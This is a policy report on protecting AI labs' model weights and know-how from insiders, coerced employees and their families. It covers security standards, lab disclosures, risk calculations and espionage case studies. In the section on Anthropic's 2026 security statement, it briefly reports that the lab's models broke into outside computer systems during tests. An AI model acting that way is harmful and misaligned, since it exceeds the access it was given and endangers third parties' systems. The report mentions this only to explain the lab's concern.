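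The rules on national origin matter most for threats made through family. A lab that asked only Chinese-born engineers about their parents would risk a lawsuit. Asking everyone with access to the weights would be safer, but the lab could still face a claim if it used the answers to take people off projects. A lab should get legal advice before asking. It could avoid most of the difficulty by instead telling everyone how to get help if someone threatens a relative, which doesn't require anyone to disclose where their relatives live.

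## What AI labs do now, and what security standards ask of them

AI labs can't copy the government's vetting, but they are hiring people who have worked under it. Some labs have also published descriptions of their security, and several groups have written security standards for AI labs. Most of these measures protect offices, company computers and work accounts, and very few extend to an employee's partner or parents.

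### What the labs have published

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after its security team concluded that the lab's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access (permission that is always on) to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so data can leave only by approved routes. In May 2025, it had announced two-person authorisation for access to the weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that store them.

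The 2026 statement does not give the number of people who can still access the weights. Anthropic published it after its models broke into outside computer systems during tests, so it was worried about the models as well as thieves. The changes should still help against a coerced engineer, because an engineer without standing access has less to hand over.

Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, but described this only as a possibility. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect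 themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has threatened an Anthropic employee.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that August that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. If a foreign government threatened an engineer's parents, a lab could face an insider and government-backed hackers working together.

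Labs' safety frameworks describe the safeguards they plan for more dangerous models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticised the versions in force in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only the second of RAND's five security levels for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level should stop most professional opportunists, but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measures. The paper predates the labs' 2026 recruitment drive, so its criticism may be out of date.

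### What newspapers report

On 24 November 2026 the Financial Times described the labs' precautions, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. According to Constantin, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

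The companies' comments were more general. OpenAI said it treated the protection of its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance. Anthropic said it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Neither company mentioned employees' families in its comments. Both have appointed former security or intelligence officials. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

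According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, the job-data company Revelio Labs counted 33 insider-risk recruitments at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. In early 2024 OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The increase in recruitment shows that the labs take insider risk more seriously, but not whether they have become harder to steal from.

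Huxiu also reports that security officers advise checking candidates' social and financial lives and even giving them lie-detector tests, though federal law bars almost all private employers from using them. It adds that security teams have no veto and that about 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of someone compromising their executives. That figure is probably a rough estimate, but a lab that monitors its engineers should monitor its chief executive too.

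After OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room, researchers called for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can see, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Mehta summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report that assessments put the overall security of both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at" that level.

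Rosen was mainly concerned about China, and level 3 is well below what a lab would need against a leading state. But RAND designed level 3 to stop insiders and crime syndicates, so falling short of it also matters when the attacker is a gang or a resentful employee.

### RAND's benchmarks

RAND's 2026 study describes what a lab would need at each security level to protect its algorithmic insights. The levels are cumulative, and the lab would also have to protect the weights of the models concerned. The table shows some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at the first four levels.

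| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring software on important computers |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for AI research; no removable drives; temporary administrator access; screening of new staff; software that looks for unusual behaviour |
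| 4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | Two people needed to open the most sensitive insights; strict rules on foreign travel; reports on relationships; remote work only from approved places; compulsory holidays |

The top of the scale includes government-standard vetting, shielded facilities and limits on researchers' communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs may need the government's help with some of these measures, and advise any lab that expects to need the measures to start planning now. They do not tell labs which level to choose. A lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2 if it thought thieves mainly wanted the weights.

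Some of these rules affect the home. At level 4, an engineer who wanted to work from her parents' house for a month would need the lab to approve it as a fixed workplace. The study also notes that attackers threaten relatives. But the personnel measures in its overview of these four levels place duties only on employees, and don't include a secure phone for a partner or a contact for a parent to call.

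### The SL5 Standard's five tiers

Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is working out how a lab could reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out the group's preliminary draft, dated March and posted online in May. They want labs, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but that does not mean either company has adopted the standard.

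The draft would give every job one of five sensitivity levels according to how close it is to the most powerful models.

| Tier | Vetting | Duties added by the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form | Secrecy agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person authorisation |
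| 5 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Special rules for people in charge of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

The lab would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Only tier 5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would always have to be present. A separate document defines the tiers in full.

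The disclosure form, which Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", is modelled on the government's security clearance form. If a lab kept the government's questions about relatives, it would run into the legal problems that private employers face when they ask about national origin. It would also create the kind of file that hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management in 2014. The draft requires the form at every tier, even for people with only basic access, which makes this worse. A lab could store much less private information if it used the long form only for staff who can access the weights.

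Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has inherent limits, since a company cannot search intelligence files. The SL5 Task Force is therefore working on two options for the highest tiers: a partnership that uses government investigators and a version that labs could run themselves. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". The same article cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. A lab that accepts government help with vetting may therefore come under pressure to exclude people by nationality.

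The draft's personnel controls include no measures for families. An engineer would have to report a foreign contact, but her husband would get no protection if that contact approached him instead.

### Industry guidance and the EU code

The leading labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes shared advice. Its *Issue Brief* on basic security recommends giving people only the access their jobs require and requiring at least two administrators for critical tasks. It also recommends phishing-resistant logins and advises against permanent credentials. To catch insiders, it recommends keeping permissions up to date, logging what people do, looking for unusual activity and training staff to notice problems among colleagues. These measures are sensible, but the brief sets no numbers or deadlines and does not mention households.

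The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately. These companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers threats from insiders and outside attackers, and includes background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased model weights. The code does not require labs to protect their workers' families.

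METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has turned the chapter into a template for labs' safety frameworks (METR, 2025). The template also draws on a California law that requires large AI developers to publish such frameworks. METR said it did not think the template was state of the art or that it reduced risks to an acceptable level. A lab could therefore adopt it in good faith and still be easy to attack through its staff.

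### Making one compromised person insufficient

A lab can't prevent every attack on its employees' private lives, so it has to limit what an attacker gains when one succeeds. An attacker who infects an engineer's laptop or threatens her father may gain full control of her work account, but he still can't get the model weights if that account has no access to them. A lab can set up most staff accounts this way.

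Two-person authorisation greatly reduces the risk from the few who do need access. In Sella Nevo's example, a lab is 98 per cent sure that each of ten employees is trustworthy, which leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one will leak the weights. If it takes two of them to get the weights out, the chance that at least two are willing is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.6 per cent, which cuts the risk by a factor of 11.

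The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which the two keyholders in Belfast could not do. The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating approvers, mainly to stop them conspiring. A lab can enforce two-person authorisation by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither part works alone. This is stronger than a setting in ordinary software, which a frightened administrator might be able to switch off.

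But a second approver who receives 20 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. The lab needs to keep requests rare and require a reason for each one.

Short-lived permissions reduce the time in which an attacker can use a stolen account. If an engineer needs to work with the weights for two hours twice a week, and her permission expires after each session, her account would have access for four hours a week, or 2.4 per cent of the time. An attacker could wait for a session, as the LastPass intruder might have done, or request access in her name, but the request would create a record and need a colleague's approval.

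### Limiting how fast data can leave

If all these controls fail, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model can still slow the theft enough for the lab to notice. At one megabyte a second, sending out a complete copy of a one-terabyte model takes about 11.6 days.

| Limit on all outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte of weights | Time to send a page of notes (3 kilobytes) |
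|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 0.000003 seconds |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 0.0003 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 0.003 seconds |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 0.03 seconds |

The delay gives the lab more time to detect the transfer. Suppose its monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the transfer on any given day. Over 11 days, the chance of detecting it at least once is 1 − 0.7¹¹, or about 98 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a system that misses a well-disguised transfer one day will probably miss it the next. A thief might also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would cut the transfer to just under three days but might make the model work less well.

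The limit has to apply to the total amount of data leaving. If ten accounts could each send a megabyte a second, someone who controlled all ten could send out the terabyte in 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft.

Such a low limit is practical only because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. One megabyte holds more than 150,000 words of plain text, so a research team could still get all the answers it can read. A service with millions of customers would need far more capacity, so the draft standard is mainly for a lab that uses its best models for its own research. Even there, anything too large for the limit would have to travel between sites on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues admit might make it infeasible to train one model at several sites.

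The limit does little to protect algorithmic insights, because a page of notes could be sent in a fraction of a second even at the slowest rate in the table. To protect them, RAND mainly recommends dividing secret work into compartments, so that few people know all of it. A researcher who knows one of five new techniques can reveal only that one, even if threatened. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include "canary traps", false information planted to help a lab trace a leak. These traps may deter a willing spy, but someone whose parent is in danger may accept being caught.

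### A programme for households

A lab could fill the gap in these standards with a voluntary programme for employees' partners and close relatives. It should start with staff who can reach the weights, control other people's access or know about several secret projects. It should also include senior executives and their assistants.

The easiest measure is to give relatives hardware keys for their personal accounts. Email should come first, because anyone who controls it can usually reset the passwords to the person's other accounts. Each person needs two keys, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Someone also has to turn off weaker recovery methods. The keys would help protect a relative's email account, but they wouldn't remove malware from the relative's computer.

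The lab could offer employees' partners a managed laptop or phone that installs its own updates and blocks unknown programs. An outside company should run these devices, and the lab should not be able to see what is on them. The partner should hold the main account, because an employee who controlled it could use it to track or spy on the partner. The device is meant as extra protection, and staff should not be allowed to use it for work.

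Family briefings should teach a few actions and spend little time on how to spot a fake, since training does little to improve that skill. A one-hour briefing could cover what to do when a stranger asks where someone works, what not to post before a trip, and which number to call if something seems wrong. Examples should include recruiters, friends and officials from several countries.

The rule of ringing back on a known number should cover any urgent request for money, a code or access. Relatives should follow it too, since someone could ring an engineer's mother, say there has been an accident at the lab and ask for the family's address. The lab can promise relatives that it will never ask them for passwords or codes by phone. If nobody answers the return call, the employee should ring another relative and then the lab's security team, which can help find the missing person without changing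 the employee's access. If the emergency turns out to be a kidnapping, they should call the police.

Staff under pressure also need confidential help from someone other than the lab's investigators. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks. A colleague with gambling debts might hesitate to confide in the team that ran that investigation, whatever the three had done. An outside lawyer or counsellor could take the first call and arrange a loan, legal advice or a safe place to stay. They would have to explain at the start what they can't keep secret, such as a theft in progress or a danger to someone's life.

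The helpline should also stay separate from routine monitoring. The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce says personnel records are especially useful for finding insiders, because conflicts at work often come before some kinds of insider crime. It also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns. If helpline calls went into the same records, few people would call again about something like a sick child's medical bills.

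Some threats are beyond what a company can handle. Nevo recommends clear procedures for staff at AI companies to contact government agencies when they receive threats or notice suspicious activity. Nevo also says that people who could undermine a vital system on their own may eventually need special protection. Two-person authorisation would be better for them than bodyguards, because fewer people could then undermine such a system alone.

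### Cost, consent and speed

The equipment is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing. Suppose a lab enrols 500 employees, each with three close relatives. Six keys at $50 each, one laptop at $1,500 and $300 of technical help come to $2,100 per employee, or about $1.05 million for the lab. Two to five of the new insider-risk staff would earn that much in a year. Replacing old devices and answering families' questions would add to the cost every year, but it would still be small for the lab.

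Privacy is a bigger problem, because a list of everyone who joined would help an attacker find employees' relatives. The lab could avoid keeping a list for keys by giving each employee a box of them without asking who will use them. Managed laptops would require a list, since the company that manages them has to know where they are. That company would also become a target, and Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems through outside suppliers' software. A lab might therefore reasonably offer keys to everyone and laptops only to the households most at risk.

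Consent is hard to guarantee. The relatives did not choose the job, and an employee who thinks promotion depends on joining may press a reluctant partner to agree. The lab should therefore never make access to its systems depend on a relative's participation, and managers should not know who has joined. Some families will refuse, so the controls on the weights have to work without their participation.

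Stronger security at work takes much more time away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the restrictions at level 3, and think levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates. In its online project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force predicts that labs will probably not reach level 5 before AI can automate much of their research.

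Competition makes such delays harder to accept. Nevo argues that a lab suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its models, and falls behind if it pays for strong security while its rivals don't. This is a good argument for common rules, and Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, has said the labs should "be required to do a lot more". The argument applies much less to protecting households. A call-back delays an urgent request by a few minutes, and a relative can set up a hardware key in an afternoon, so a lab can start on both without waiting for its competitors or a new law.

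## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A lab that can't introduce every protection at once could start with those that would have stopped attacks elsewhere. The table compares nine cases. "Proven" means a court, a regulator or the organisation itself has established the main facts. "Alleged" means prosecutors have brought charges that no jury has decided. "Claimed" means officials have blamed someone without proving it in court.

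| Case | Route in | Part played by a relative or private device | Employee or target | What the attacker got | How it came to light | Control most likely to have stopped it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass, 2022 | Unpatched program | Engineer's home computer | Unaware | Backups of customers' vaults | Automatic alerts, after the theft | Work vaults open only on managed devices | Proven; attacker unknown |
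| Twitter, 2014–2015 | Contacts made through work | Bank account in a father's name; hoped-for help for another father | One paid; one allegedly hoping for a reward | Users' private details, allegedly | First clue unclear; logs later showed the searches | A stated reason for every search | Proven for Abouammo, with one conviction reversed; alleged for Alzabarah |
| Fox Hunt, 2016–2019 | Pressure through family | Father flown in; sister threatened | Coerced | The man's address, but not his return | Unclear | None that an employer could provide | Proven against three men, one later pardoned |
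| GE Aviation, 2017–2018 | Invitation to speak in China | Family wedding; files on a personal computer | Deceived about the host | No design secrets, as far as is known | FBI interviewed the engineer | Clean travel laptop; quick approval of talks | Proven |
| East Germany, 1950s–1980s | Romance | The partner was the spy | Usually deceived about the partner | Thousands of secret documents | Often a defector or informer | Limits on copying | Proven in many cases |
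| Northern Bank, 2004 | Armed men at two homes | Relatives held hostage | Coerced | £26.5 million | The cash was missing | Approver at another site; limit on cash released | Robbery proven; IRA's role claimed |
| Palantir, 2026 | Surveillance in cafés and at homes | Relatives listed in profiles | Unaware at first | Photographs of screens | An employee called 911 | Confidential work kept off screens in public | Alleged |
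| OpenAI, 2026 | Employee's access to the building | Wife's chatbot account; personal computer | Acting alone, on the current charge | Dozens of recordings | Staff found a device | Locked room; regular searches | Alleged |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2014 | Contractor's login | None in the break-in, but relatives' details were stolen | Unclear | Files on 21.5 million people | The agency found the intrusion months later | Second login step | Theft proven; China's role claimed |

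The entries in the controls column are judgements, because an attacker who met one obstacle might have found a way round it. Most of the controls listed restrict what a person or an account can do, and few depend on the employer knowing whom to distrust.

### Whom the attackers chose

In five of the nine cases (LastPass, Twitter, GE, East Germany and the Northern Bank), the attackers targeted people with access to what they wanted. LastPass is the clearest example, because only four engineers had the decryption key and the attacker targeted one of them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker combined information from the first LastPass break-in and a breach at a third party. Data stolen from an unrelated company can therefore help an attacker reach an engineer at home.

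Many of these people were not prominent. They included secretaries, a bank supervisor and a manager who helped celebrities with their Twitter accounts. A lab that protected staff by seniority would have missed most of them.

The other cases fit this pattern less well. Igor D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him profiles of selected Palantir employees, but he also photographed the screens of whichever employees he could find in cafés. In the Disney case, the hacker put malware in a free program and seems to have waited to see who installed it. Abdulrahman Alfozan was already an OpenAI employee, and prosecutors say he hid a recorder in a room he had no right to enter. A lab therefore also needs basic protection for people with no special access.

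### Deception, money and threats

Attackers relied mainly on deceiving the employee in two cases, GE and East Germany, and on coercion in two others, Fox Hunt and the Northern Bank. One East German agent used both, deceiving a secretary and then frightening her into helping him. The table has too few cases to show whether deception is more common than coercion.

The cases differ more clearly in what the attackers wanted. In seven they wanted information, and none of these involved a known threat to a relative. In the two that did, the attackers wanted cash in one and a fugitive's return in the other. This fits Herbig's study of American spies, in which coercion played a part for only 5 per cent. It suggests that a lab should expect a friendly approach or a hacked device more often than a threat. But the lab still has to prepare for threats, because they can work on people who would refuse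 any other approach.

Relatives played different parts. Some were hostages, one lent his name to a bank account, and one owned a chatbot account that her husband allegedly used. In a case outside the table, Bloomberg's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports charges against two sisters and the husband of one of them, all accused of conspiring to steal secrets about the processor in Google's phones. Both sisters had worked at Google, and the husband had applied there several times without getting a job.

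If those charges are true, the husband was an accomplice. Giving relatives security keys and teaching them to call back on a known number would protect them from an attacker, but it wouldn't stop a relative who was helping one. Limits on what an employee can copy would work in both cases.

### Who noticed first

LastPass is the only case in the table where automatic monitoring clearly produced the first alert about the theft, and that alert came weeks after the attacker had finished copying the backups. According to Computer Weekly, the activity was hard to tell from normal work because the attacker was using an engineer's valid login.

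In several other cases, people noticed the problem first. A Palantir employee realised a car was following her, defectors named East German agents, and OpenAI staff found a device behind a television. Not all of this was chance, since the Palantir employee was alert and OpenAI may have been searching the room routinely. In both companies' cases, security cameras then helped identify a suspect. Monitoring was most useful once someone had told investigators where and when to look.

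More recent allegations suggest that OpenAI may have found only part of what was happening. On 5 October, five days after staff found the first device, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room. They allegedly found a second, similar recorder in it, along with Alfozan's wallet and identity card, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

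Prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that these allegedly include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. OpenAI thinks the device behind the television was placed there around 28 September. If both dates are right, most of the recordings must have been made with another device, such as a second recorder or a phone, which OpenAI missed for weeks.

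Alfozan denies the charge, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. The recordings could turn out to be harmless, but a company can't check what an employee stores on a computer at home.

### Why public cases cannot give a rate

All these cases became public, so they can't show how often such attacks happen or succeed. To work out a rate, someone would need to know how many people attackers approached, including those who refused, those who never noticed and those who gave in without anyone finding out.

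The missing cases could also distort the comparison between methods. Suppose that spies run 20 operations by deception and 20 by threatening relatives. If ten of the deceptions become public but only two of the threats, because frightened families keep quiet, deception will look five times as common as threats when it is equally common. The bias could also make coercion look too common, because a hostage who escapes will probably call the police, while someone deceived by a false recruiter may never realise it.

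Whether a case becomes public also depends on what the attacker took. The ICO investigated LastPass because the company lost personal data about customers in Britain. A lab that lost only model weights might not face a similar inquiry.

Palantir's losses are unclear partly because even a detailed court document may leave out a great deal. FBI agent Winston Wong, who wrote the affidavit against D'iu, said it contained only the facts needed to show probable cause. Prosecutors have not described any stolen data, but this is therefore weak evidence that D'iu's handlers got none.

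Prosecutors also choose which cases to announce and how to describe them. In the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor in northern California called the alleged plot against Palantir "state-sponsored". The same office has not charged Alfozan with working for any government. The two arrests came three weeks apart, which may be because attacks on technology staff are increasing or only because investigators are looking harder.

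### How the number of people changes the risk

The real rate is unknown, but a calculation with an invented one can still help a lab choose between controls. Suppose each person who can approve a copy of the weights has a 1 per cent chance a year of being compromised by an attacker, whether through malware, threats or any other means, and that these risks are independent.

With 200 such people, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of them in a year is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The chance of compromising exactly one is about 27 per cent (200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹), so the chance of compromising two or more is about 60 per cent.

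| People with access | Risk to each person a year | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 1.7% |

If one person can copy the weights alone, the lab's risk is the chance that at least one qualifying person is compromised. If copying takes two people, the risk is at most the chance that at least two are compromised. Two-person authorisation therefore cuts the risk by less than a third when 200 people qualify, but by a factor of about 11 when only 20 do. An attacker who needs two people has a good chance of finding them among 200, who form 19,900 possible pairs, while 20 people form only 190.

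In the last row, making everyone ten times harder to compromise has almost the same effect as removing nine-tenths of the people from the list. Removing people is likely to be much easier, because a lab can withdraw a permission in minutes, while nobody knows how to make an engineer ten times harder to deceive.

The 60 per cent figure overstates the danger in one way, because two compromised people can be used together only if the same attacker controls both at the same time. A lab can also make this harder by having its system pick the approver at random. A compromised engineer's request would then have about a 1 per cent chance of reaching another compromised person. If every compromised person in the group of 200 tried once, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 2 per cent a year. An attacker could keep trying, so the lab would have to investigate rejected requests.

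### When one attack reaches two people

Multiplying two people's individual risks understates the chance of losing both if a single attack can compromise them together. In Belfast, the gang took control of both keyholders on the same night. If each had faced an independent risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of losing both in the same year would have been 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Adding a one in 1,000 chance that a gang goes to both homes together would raise the total to about 11 in 10,000, with ten of the 11 coming from the joint attack.

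Making each keyholder more careful would barely change that total, but choosing the second approver at random would reduce it much more. The group of possible approvers shouldn't be too small, because if only two people can approve a copy, an attacker knows exactly whose families to threaten.

An attacker can also reach two or more employees at once without violence. Several engineers may have the same outdated program at home, or the attacker may take over one engineer's email account and use it to write to the others. If two relatives work at the same lab, a threat to one family member, such as a parent, could put pressure on both. A lab could bar close relatives and partners from approving each other's requests without treating any of them as suspects.

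### Protecting weights and protecting know-how

The lessons of LastPass and the Northern Bank apply most directly to model weights. A lab keeps its weights in a place it controls, as LastPass did with its vault backups and the bank with its cash, so it can decide which devices can reach them, how many people must approve access and how fast the files can leave.

The lesson from Twitter about removing unnecessary access also applies to model weights, but Twitter's records were so much smaller that an employee could have read a critic's phone number off the screen and repeated it in a message. Algorithmic insights can leak in the same way.

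The Palantir and OpenAI cases are mainly relevant to conversations and know-how. An attacker could learn how a lab trained a model by taking photographs from a nearby café table or recording through a microphone, but could not steal the model's weights either way. The GE case is relevant to both files and know-how, because a clean laptop would have protected the engineer's files but not what he said in his talk.

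For know-how, a lab should look at the chance that at least one person is compromised, because a researcher can explain a method without a colleague's approval. In the example, that chance is 87 per cent if 200 people know the same secret. If the lab divides its work into ten secrets and tells each one to a different group of 20, the chance of losing any particular secret falls to 18 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten leaks is still 87 per cent, but a single leak reveals much less.

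Such divisions are hard to maintain among executives, who need to discuss several projects together. A recorder in a room like the one at OpenAI could pick up secrets that the lab had kept apart everywhere else. Searching such rooms and keeping phones out of them would protect those conversations better than adding another approver for the weights.
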